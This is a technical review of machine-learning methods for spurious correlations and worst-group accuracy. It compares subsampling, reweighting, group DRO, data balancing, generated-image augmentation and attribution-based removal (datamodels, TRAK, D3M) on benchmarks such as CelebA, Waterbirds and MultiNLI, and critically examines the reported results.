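Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CelebA and Waterbirds and a pretrained language model on MultiNLI and CivilComments. They tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on the validation sets and ran each combination of settings five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
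|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
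| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling comes within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, and MultiNLI accounts for the whole difference. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Among the methods that use group labels in training, Idrissi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI.

For MultiNLI, Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation is mild because so few sentence pairs contain a negation word. Removing the correlation completely brings little benefit and discards most of the data, since group subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can put extra weight on the weak groups without fully balancing the data. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and support it with a single hand-picked sentence pair.

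Class subsampling did worse than standard training on average. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that randomly discarding examples may remove too many from the worst group. That could be true on Waterbirds, where class subsampling cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. But the smallest group in CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments belongs to the smaller class, which class subsampling keeps whole. On MultiNLI, class subsampling scored 2.7 points below standard training, even though the classes are so nearly equal that it discards only 0.15% of the pairs. Chance and tuning can evidently produce a difference that large between two methods that use almost the same data, which is a reason to give little weight to the smaller differences in the table.

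All of these averages fall if the developer picks settings by average accuracy instead. The next table shows them after subtracting the drops that Idrissi and colleagues reported. "Weak regularization" means no early stopping and only a slight penalty on large weights.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularization | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
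| Standard training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 | 74 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 | 19 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 39 |

A developer with group labels only for the validation set can reach a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% with class reweighting, while one who uses group labels only in training reaches at most 68.4%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model. Few developers would face exactly this choice, because anyone with group-labelled training data can set some aside for validation, but the result suggests adding group labels to validation data first.

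Comparing running times by epochs alone is misleading, because an epoch (one pass through the training set) is shorter on a subsampled set. On CelebA, the best subsampling run stopped after about 8 passes through 5,548 images, while the best group DRO run made about 15 passes through 162,770, processing 55 times as many images in total. On Waterbirds, subsampling processed more images than group DRO (about 39,000, compared with 29,000), because it needed 175 passes through its 224 images while group DRO needed only 6 through all 4,795.

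### Why discarding examples can beat reweighting them

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found that subsampling worked better than reweighting for large models, even though reweighting keeps all the data. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With subsampling, making the network larger lowered worst-group error instead of raising it.

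The memorization account explains the difference. Once a linear model can fit every training example, reweighting the examples no longer changes the solution it reaches, but discarding some of them changes what it has to fit. In the simulation with 3,000 examples, the model relied on the spurious features because they left only 300 examples to memorize, compared with about 476 for the core features. Subsampling keeps 150 examples from each of the four groups. The spurious features are then wrong half the time and still leave 300 examples to memorize, but the core features leave only about 95.

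The weak-regularization column in the table fits this account. With little to keep the networks from memorizing the training set, group reweighting lost 12 points and group subsampling lost 1.5.

Idrissi and colleagues also point out that reweighting resembles subsampling if training stops early. After $k$ random draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples that the model has seen is

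$$N\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\big)^k\Big).$$

Early in training, the model has seen every blond man many times but only some of the people without blond hair. The paper reports that a CelebA model stopped after three epochs has seen 44% of the majority examples, but the formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. The paper's best reweighted model on CelebA stopped after about six epochs, when it had seen nearly all the examples, so the resemblance can't explain much of its performance.

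Because subsampling works well, Idrissi and colleagues question the common advice to collect more data. Whether more data helps depends on which group it comes from. More pictures of landbirds on land would not enlarge the balanced version of Waterbirds, but each new picture of a waterbird on land would let the developer keep one more picture from every other group.

### How the tails of the data move the boundary

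Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues give a second explanation, which involves no memorization, in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022). They study the maximum-margin classifier, the linear boundary that leaves the widest gap between the training examples of the two classes. Its position depends only on the outermost examples of each class, and these are usually more extreme in a larger sample.

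The effect is easiest to see when each example is a single number. Suppose the large class has $p$ examples centred on $-\mu$, the small class has $m$ examples centred on $\mu$, and both have the same symmetric spread. The best boundary for the worse-off class is zero. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost example of the large class and the leftmost example of the small one. To estimate where those are, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a draw centred on zero falls below $x$, and define

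$$U(t) = F^{-1}\big(1-\tfrac{1}{t}\big).$$

A single draw exceeds $U(t)$ with probability $1/t$, so the largest of $t$ draws usually lies near $U(t)$. The boundary is then at about

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(-\mu+U(p)\big)+\big(\mu-U(m)\big)\Big] = \tfrac12\big[U(p)-U(m)\big].$$

With 10,000 examples in the large class, 100 in the small one, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $\mu = 4$, $U(10{,}000)$ is 3.72 and $U(100)$ is 2.33, which puts the boundary at 0.70, on the small class's side. The classifier gets about 1 in 2,100 new examples of the small class wrong, compared with 1 in 32,000 for a boundary at zero. If we cut the large class to 100 examples, the two terms cancel and the boundary is at zero on average. It still varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.3, less than half the shift that subsampling removes.

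Now suppose that each class is spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, with the two intervals touching at zero. Here $U(t) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac1t$, and the boundary shifts by only about 0.005, because 100 examples already nearly reach the end of the interval and 10,000 can't go past it. Subsampling doesn't help, because the random error in a boundary based on 100 examples per class is also about 0.005 on average.

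Chaudhuri and colleagues prove versions of both results for broader families of distributions. When the groups rather than the classes are unequal in size, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. The larger groups extend further toward it, so the widest gap runs partly along the spurious feature. The proof that standard training produces a spurious classifier requires the larger groups to extend further than the small ones by at least twice the spurious feature's effect. For normally distributed data with groups of 10,000 and 100, this difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, so the proof covers only spurious features that move the data by less than about 0.7 standard deviations, and many real ones probably move it more.

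To check whether their theory could apply to real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced a trained network's features to the four directions that explained about 99% of the variation, then refitted a linear classifier on data subsampled to balance the groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, similar to the gains with all 2,048 features. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 90%. So subsampling also helps when there are too few features to memorize much. The evidence that the tails of the feature distribution explain this benefit is weaker. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the features are not uniformly distributed, but they did not change the tails of real data to see whether the benefit disappeared.

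### Whether groups need equal shares

Both explanations concern how to reach a balanced set, and neither shows that equal shares are the best target. Pan and colleagues examined other mixes in a model where each example has a core feature and a spurious feature, both normally distributed. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly each feature reveals its attribute. The classifier is the best linear one for the training mix. It gives the spurious feature a weight of $\tau$ relative to the core feature and adds an offset $b$ that favours one label. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, and $s$ equal to 1 if the attribute matches the label and −1 if it does not, a group's accuracy is

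$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$.

Pan and colleagues set $m_1 = m_2 = 2$ and calculated adjusted accuracy, the plain average of the four group accuracies, for about 118,000 mixes of the groups. Equal shares gave 0.921, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 0.918.

No mix can beat equal shares in this model, because the classifier is the best one for its training mix and the test mix has equal shares. But some very unequal mixes can match them. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the same attribute value appears in 90% of the examples with each label. The group shares are then 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%, but the attribute doesn't help predict the label. Both $\tau$ and $b$ are zero, and every group has an accuracy of 0.921. The model assumes unlimited data, so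 it leaves out the extra errors that would occur in practice in a group with a 5% share because it has few examples.

A mix with good adjusted accuracy can still lower worst-group accuracy. If the attribute matches the label in about 64% of the examples with each label, $\tau$ is 0.1 and adjusted accuracy is 0.918. Accuracy is 0.939 in the groups where the attribute matches the label and 0.897 in the other two. Compared with the best mix, the worst group loses 2.4 points and the average loses 0.3.

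Pan and colleagues use the model to decide which examples to add next:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure its accuracy on each of the four groups.
2. Solve the four accuracy equations for $m_1$, $m_2$, $\tau$ and $b$.
3. Describe the current mix by three numbers: the share of examples with label 1 and, for each label, the share whose attribute matches it.
4. Calculate how adjusted accuracy would change with each of these numbers, and move the mix a small step in the direction of the steepest increase.
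5. Repeat the calculation from the new mix, and collect examples to match.

They compared this rule with moving straight toward equal shares on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars, from three starting mixes. After 15 steps, worst-group accuracy was higher with the rule in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. In adjusted accuracy, the advantage was statistically significant in seven of the 12, with three runs each. They chose starting mixes for which the model predicted a large advantage, and in all three, one label made up at least 86% of the examples. From many other mixes, the two directions are nearly the same.

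In one experiment, a version of Waterbirds had groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444 images, and worst-group accuracy was 37.6%. Repeating images until every group had 6,404 used each image in the smallest group about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy fell slightly to 36.6%. The rule's target group sizes were 5,799, 857, 6,404 and 811, which used each of those 28 images about 31 times, and worst-group accuracy rose to 54.1%. With these sizes, the labels are almost equally common, but the groups are still very unequal. The label and attribute are nearly uncorrelated, because the same attribute appears in 87% of the examples with one label and 89% of those with the other.

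They also tried discarding images, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% with the rule's target and 83.7% with equal groups. But the reported adjusted accuracy for equal groups is 77.7%, and this average of the four groups' accuracies can't be lower than the lowest of them. At least one of the figures for equal groups must be wrong, so we can learn little from this comparison.

On real images, some unequal mixes scored higher than equal shares. With one network on Waterbirds, the best tenth of 343 mixes had adjusted accuracies of 95.9% to 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for equal shares. Each mix was run only once, so some of the best may have been lucky. When Pan and colleagues tried the same mixes with a different network, the accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 97.3%, compared with 96.1% for equal shares. Equal shares therefore look like a safe target but stricter than necessary, especially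 if, as Alloula and colleagues found, accuracy on some groups improves almost as much with other groups' examples as with their own.

### When balancing leaves a shortcut

Even perfect balance between a label and an attribute doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the attribute. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when it does. They consider joint balancing, which weights each example by

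$$\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)},$$

so that the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ become independent. Joint balancing keeps the overall frequency of each label and each attribute, and it produces equal groups only if those frequencies were equal to begin with.

A model trained to the optimum on jointly balanced data will do equally well however strongly the label and attribute correlate later, and as well as possible, if the original data meet two conditions:

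- Among examples with the same label, the core feature does not depend on the attribute.
- Among examples with the same attribute, the rest of the input carries no information about the label or the core feature.

Waterbirds should come close to meeting both conditions, since its makers pasted the birds onto separate backgrounds. The conditions are sufficient for balancing to work, but not necessary.

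Schrouff and colleagues then built some datasets that met the conditions and others that broke them. In the digit tasks, a network classified handwritten digits as below or above 5, and the spurious attribute controlled the colour of a patch of noise at the top of the image. In the review tasks, a language model predicted whether readers had rated an Amazon review as helpful, and the attribute controlled a meaningless ending added to common words. The accuracies below come from test data without the spurious correlation.

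| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, correlated | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits, balanced, with a second spurious mark | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, balanced, colour depends on label and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, classes balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, label and attribute balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing worked well on the plain digits. It failed when the images also had a green cross whose position correlated with the label, because the balancing did not account for that position. This problem is likely to be common in practice, since a dataset rarely has only one spurious attribute.

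The worst-group accuracy of 0% has a different cause. In that training set, the noise had one colour if the label and the attribute were both 0, and a second colour otherwise. Balancing the label and attribute didn't change this rule, so the first colour still guaranteed a label of 0. In the test images, the colour no longer depended on the label. If the network had learned to always predict 0 for the first colour, it would have mislabelled every test image with this colour and a label of 1, which fits the result.

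On the reviews, balancing made accuracy steadier but left it low, because the text influences the label, whereas in the digit tasks the label determines the core feature. Suppose that half of all reviews are well written and half are about popular products, independently of each other. A review has a 90% chance of being rated "helpful" if both are true, 50% if one is, and 10% if neither is. Popularity then correlates with the rating. To remove this correlation, a developer has to give extra weight to unhelpful reviews of popular products, which are mostly badly written, and to helpful reviews of unpopular products, which are mostly well written. After balancing, about 40% of the reviews of popular products are well written, compared with 60% for unpopular ones, so popularity is now correlated with writing quality, the feature that the model should use.

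Because of this new correlation, combining balancing with a model intervention can be worse than using only one of them. One common intervention adds a penalty when the model's output depends on the attribute. On the original review data, a strong enough penalty made accuracy steady across different correlations. On the balanced data, the same penalty reduces the model's use of writing quality, because quality now depends on the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues found lower accuracy on the balanced data at similar penalty strengths.

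They also tried to diagnose a real dataset, CelebA. Balancing it raised a network's worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and pretraining raised that to 72.6%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87.4%. A penalty on the original data gave only 14.6%. They suspect from this pattern that other attributes also correlate with blond hair. They may be right, but they used only 4,096 balanced images. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.6% with 5,548 images, a different network and more tuning, so part of the gap probably has other causes.

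### Balancing every feature at once

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that developers can't solve the problem of unlisted attributes in language data by balancing all of them, because doing so either leaves some shortcuts in or removes everything worth learning.

Their first example has four training phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" means, and "very good" will then mislead it in "not very good". To prevent this, the developer would have to balance pairs of words as well.

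Balancing pairs of features can remove the signal a model needs to learn the task. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The two inputs together determine the label, though neither predicts it alone. If the developer balances the pairs too, each pair of values appears equally often with both labels, and the model has nothing left to learn. The same happens with any text dataset if the developer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the signal.

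The argument is strongest against automatic filters, which discard examples that are easy for an existing model. As models improve, these filters remove subtler patterns, and new models soon solve the filtered datasets anyway. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. The argument is weaker against balancing one named attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds, because the developer has decided that the background should not matter. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. With two labels and ten such attributes, there are 2,048 groups. CelebA's training set would average 79 images per group, and many groups would be empty.

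Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model that has never encountered the correlation can't do this. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have datasets with more negation, sarcasm and other contexts that override the default, and models that can decline to answer. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm and balancing is worthwhile despite its limits.

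### Filling small groups with generated examples

Subsampling wastes data and reweighting repeats the same few examples. Image generators offer a third option, which is to make new examples for the small groups. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, do this without group labels:

1. Convert each training image into a list of numbers with a pretrained network, and sort the images of each class into clusters.
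2. Fine-tune an image generator (Stable Diffusion) on prompts that combine the class name with a new code word for the cluster.
3. Generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from rare clusters, and train a classifier on the real and generated images together.
4. Generate a smaller set with equal numbers from each cluster, after merging near-duplicates, and refit the classifier's last layer on it.

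SAGE assumes that images with the same spurious attribute end up in the same clusters. On Waterbirds, two of the clusters, with 25 images each, showed birds on the wrong background. SAGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photos in which the surroundings correlate with the animal. The first two results are nearly the same as those Idrissi and colleagues got from group subsampling (89.1% and 85.6%), which needs group labels.

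Adding generated images to the training set accounts for only a small part of the gain. The table gives worst-group accuracy when Luo and colleagues used each part of the method separately.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Plus generated images, class name only | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Plus generated images, mostly from rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
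| Real images only, last layer refitted on balanced generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

Images generated from the class name alone did not reliably help, presumably because they barely change the balance of the training set. Generating images for the rare clusters added four to six points. Refitting the last layer on a few hundred balanced images helped far more on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though the rest of the network had trained only on real images.

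The last row shows the best of three sizes for the balanced set. On MetaShift, the smallest set gave 62.6%, lower than no refitting, and the largest gave 73.4%. A developer without group labels would have trouble choosing a size, so the figures may overstate what the method achieves in practice.

Generators can also use more information about the groups. Clustered DreamBooth (Basu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a generator for each cluster within known groups. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, it reaches 88.1% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA. DDB (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) uses a separate segmentation model to help replace the spurious part of an image, and it reaches 93.0% and 85.8%. On CelebA, three different generators and plain group subsampling come within two points of each other, a difference too small to rank them on a test set with 180 blond men.

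## Finding and removing the examples that cause the errors

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups at random. Some of those examples may harm the weak groups much more than others, so a developer who could identify the most harmful ones could discard fewer. Data attribution estimates how much each training example raises or lowers a model's performance on given test examples. D3M, a method from Jain and colleagues, uses these estimates to choose which examples to remove. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set.

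### Writing a prediction as a sum

In principle, we could measure an example's effect by training the model with and without it. For 50,000 examples this would take 50,000 extra training runs, and the effect of one example would often be smaller than the random variation between runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated all the effects together:

1. Train a network on a random half of the training set.
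2. Record its margin on a test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
3. Repeat this for many other random halves.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of training examples in each half.

They call this formula a datamodel. For a test example $z$ and a set of training examples $D$, it predicts a margin of

$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i,$$

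plus a constant. The number $\tau(z)_i$ is the contribution of training example $i$. If it is positive, the model does better on $z$ when example $i$ is in the training set.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and used the same networks for every test image. On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Part of this correlation arises only because some test images are easier than others, but the predictions also worked for individual images.

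The effect of removing harmful examples is harder to predict than the effect of removing random ones. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen for their likely effect on a particular test image, and retrained the model. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the model's output on that test image was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images.

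The largest contributions came from training images that looked like the test image. These images tended to help if they had the same label as the test image and hurt if they had a different one.

### Estimating the contributions from gradients

Few developers can train 300,000 networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get similar contributions from far fewer. They define the margin slightly differently, as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The method works as follows:

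1. Train a network on a random part of the data.
2. For each training and test example, calculate the gradient of the margin, which shows how a small change in each weight would change it. Near the trained weights, the network behaves roughly like a linear model that takes these gradients as its inputs.
3. Multiply each gradient, which can have millions of entries, by a random matrix to get a much shorter list $g(z)$. This roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
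4. Apply a standard approximation for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
5. Repeat with other networks and average the results.

With $p_i$ as the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training example $i$, the formula in step 4 is

$$\tau(z)_i = g(z)^\top \Big(\sum_j g(z_j)\, g(z_j)^\top\Big)^{-1} g(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

(Jain and colleagues print the last factor with the test example's probability, probably by mistake, since the derivation uses the training example's.)

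Suppose the shortened gradients have only two entries, and are $(1,0)$ for 100 nearly identical training examples and $(0,1)$ for one unusual example. The matrix in the middle then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. If a test example has the gradient $(1,1)$, which is equally similar to both kinds, and $1-p_i$ is 0.2 for every training example, then each common example contributes 0.002 and the unusual one contributes 0.2. A common example contributes less because the network can still learn the same thing from the other 99 if we remove it.

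The factor $1-p_i$ makes the contribution small when the network is already confident about the training example, possibly because it has memorized the example. Jain and colleagues average over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data, so about half of the networks weren't trained on a given example and can't have memorized it.

To check the contributions, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the training data and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. TRAK predicted the margins about as well as datamodels did, with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. But targeted removal often leaves out most of the examples of one kind, which random halves rarely do.

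### The steps of D3M

Given the contributions, D3M takes four steps:

1. For each group $g$ in the validation set, average the contributions of training example $i$ over the group's validation examples. Call the result $\tau(g)_i$.
2. Measure the average loss $\ell_g$ of an ordinary model on each group, and give groups with a higher loss more weight.
3. Give each training example the weighted average of its contributions as its score:

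$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}}.$$

4. Remove every example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

The setting $\beta$ controls how much extra weight the score gives to groups on which the model does badly. At $\beta = 0$, all groups count equally. As $\beta$ grows, the score comes to depend only on the worst group, which is a poor choice if the model does badly on several. Jain and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ without tuning it. This mildly favors the weaker groups, so two groups with losses of 0.6 and 0.2 would get weights of about 60% and 40%.

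In an invented example, a model that labels faces as young or old has a loss of 1.3 on old women and 0.2 on old men. Since $e^{1.3} = 3.67$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.22$, the groups' weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The training set has four examples. The first raises the margin by 0.8 on one validation photograph of an old woman and by 0.4 on another, so its average contribution for that group is 0.6. The other averages are calculated the same way.

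| Training example | Old women | Old men | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old woman | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.475 | keep |
| Gray-haired woman labelled young | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.200 | remove |
| Old man with sideburns | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.100 | remove |
| Old man with glasses | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.050 | keep |

For the man with sideburns, the score is 0.75 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.1. If both groups had equal weight, his score would be +0.1 and he would stay in the training set. If only old women counted, the man with glasses would be removed too. Adding the individual effects, removing the second and third examples should raise the average margin by 0.5 for old women and lower it by 0.3 for old men.

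If contributions added up exactly, removing every example with a negative score would give the highest possible weighted average margin. It wouldn't necessarily give the highest worst-group accuracy, because increasing the margin on a photograph that the model already labels correctly raises the average without correcting any errors. Jain and colleagues found that the rule removes slightly too many examples, so a developer may do better by using the validation set to search for the best number to remove.

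The scores are also approximate. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed the error from each step of TRAK. The leave-one-out formula adds little error. Treating the network as linear can add an error as large as the effect being estimated, and shortening the gradients can also add substantial error. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of the training examples, but it does separate examples with a large effect from those with a small one.

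This matters for D3M because its cutoff is at zero, where the examples' effects are smallest and errors can easily change their sign. The damage may be limited, since each of these examples makes little difference on its own. Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples, but the image networks in the D3M experiments have many more parameters than examples.

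### Results on four tasks

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on three of the usual benchmarks and on CelebA-Age, a version of CelebA in which the label is young or old. Young women and old men make up 40,000 of its training examples, while old women and young men make up 10,000. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA (blond) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
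|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | none | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group reweighting | training, validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group subsampling | training, validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
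| Group DRO | training, validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

On CelebA-Age, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6% by removing about 10,000 examples. (Another figure in the paper, 2.4 times fewer than balancing removes, implies 12,500.) Balancing the groups removed 30,000 examples and reached only 68.5%. Even if all 10,000 examples D3M removed came from the two larger groups, those groups would still outnumber the other two by 3 to 1, so gender would remain a strong clue to age. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from which examples D3M removed. Group reweighting also reached 75.6% without removing any examples, but it needed group labels for the training set.

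Last-layer retraining did better on Waterbirds because the dataset, unusually, has more waterbirds on land in its validation set (133) than in its training set (56). Last-layer retraining fits the final layer on the validation images, so it learns from these 133 birds. D3M uses them only to calculate scores. It can remove harmful training images but can't add to the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set.

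Some of the rival methods score lower in the D3M paper than elsewhere. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scores 72.5%, compared with 87.1% in the work of Idrissi and colleagues, and Just Train Twice scores 63.6%, compared with 85.6%. The two papers used different networks and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but D3M's large leads over these two methods are probably due in part to weak baselines. The D3M paper also reports two figures for D3M on MultiNLI, 76.0% in one table and 75.5% in another.

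D3M also improved balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies, on all four tasks. It rose from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds. Jain and colleagues criticize older data interventions for lowering accuracy on data as skewed as the training set. These results don't show whether D3M's removals do the same, because balanced accuracy gives the small groups much more weight than they have in such data.

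### Doing without group labels

Auto-D3M infers the groups by checking which training examples each prediction depends on, then applies the same steps. In Waterbirds, for example, predictions for waterbirds on land might depend mainly on the few training images of waterbirds on land, while predictions for waterbirds on water depend on the many ordinary ones.

For each class, the method arranges the contributions in a matrix $T$, with one row per validation example and one column per training example. It then finds the top principal component, the direction along which the rows vary most. For example, with two training examples and four validation examples, the rows might be $(3,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,3)$. These vary most along $(1,-1)$, and their dot products with that vector are 3, 3, −3 and −3, so a threshold at zero splits the validation examples into two groups.

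Real projections rarely split so cleanly, so the developer has to choose a threshold. Jain and colleagues set it so that the worse-performing group contains 35% of the validation examples in each class, but men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. If the proportion in the validation set is similar, men can make up at most about a sixth of the guessed group for blond hair. That may be one reason worst-group accuracy on this task is 83.8% with guessed groups and 90.0% with real ones.

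On MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through the components and picked one that separated sentence pairs with negation words from those without, instead of using the top component. Someone who didn't already suspect negation might not have picked it, so the 75.0% on MultiNLI is weaker evidence that the method finds unknown groups. They used no group labels to choose settings when retraining.

### Finding groups in ImageNet

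ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has no standard groups. Jain and colleagues held out 10% of its training set, calculated contributions for those images, and examined the top principal component for several classes. The component separated photographs of tench, a kind of fish, with a person from those without, and cooked cauliflower from uncooked.

They then tried to improve the classifier in two ways. In one, a person described the difference and assigned the validation images to groups by hand, and D3M used these labels. In the other, Auto-D3M assigned the groups automatically. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

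| Class | Difference between groups | Standard training | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | red coat or not | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Tench | person present or not | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Cauliflower | cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry | on a plate or not | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points, from 64.0% to 63.7% at worst. The gains within classes are less certain than they look because each class has only 50 test images, so one image in a group of 20 changes that group's accuracy by five points. The 1.9-point gain for tench with automatic groups could easily be due to chance, but the 30-point gain for red wolves with hand-made groups is much less likely to be.

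*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the published version of the work by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, also covers the ImageNet classes snorkel, howler monkey and dog sled. For these classes, removing every example with a negative score discarded too many examples. The losses used for weighting came only from the target class, so the scores didn't account for the other classes. Jain and colleagues therefore used the held-out images to search for the best number of examples to remove.

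### What the method removes

CelebA has extra annotations for features such as glasses and beards, so Jain and colleagues could see which kinds of photograph had the lowest average scores on CelebA-Age. The five lowest-scoring kinds showed young people with gray hair, young people with blond hair, and old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns.

Gray-haired young people fit the pattern Ilyas and colleagues found, because they look like members of the old groups but have the opposite label. Stubble, bushy eyebrows and sideburns may do harm in another way. Learning to treat them as signs of age would help the model with old men but not with old women.

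Many of the photographs in these five categories were also mislabelled, such as young people with platinum blond hair annotated as gray-haired. Removing all five categories and retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, an improvement about 60% as large as D3M's. The rule is easier to explain than a list of 10,000 scores, but it also removes photographs of young people who really do have gray hair. A model trained without them could fail on this group, and nobody would notice unless the group was labelled in the test set.

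### Why wrong labels hurt small groups

Wrong labels tend to end up in small groups. Suppose annotators had mistakenly marked 1% of the non-blond men in CelebA's training set as blond. That low error rate would affect about 675 photographs. Only 1,387 men in the set are labeled blond, so almost half of those labels would be wrong.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping labels at random. They defined groups by sex or race alone and mainly measured calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Flipping 5% of the training labels could noticeably change calibration for the smallest group, and larger groups were less sensitive.

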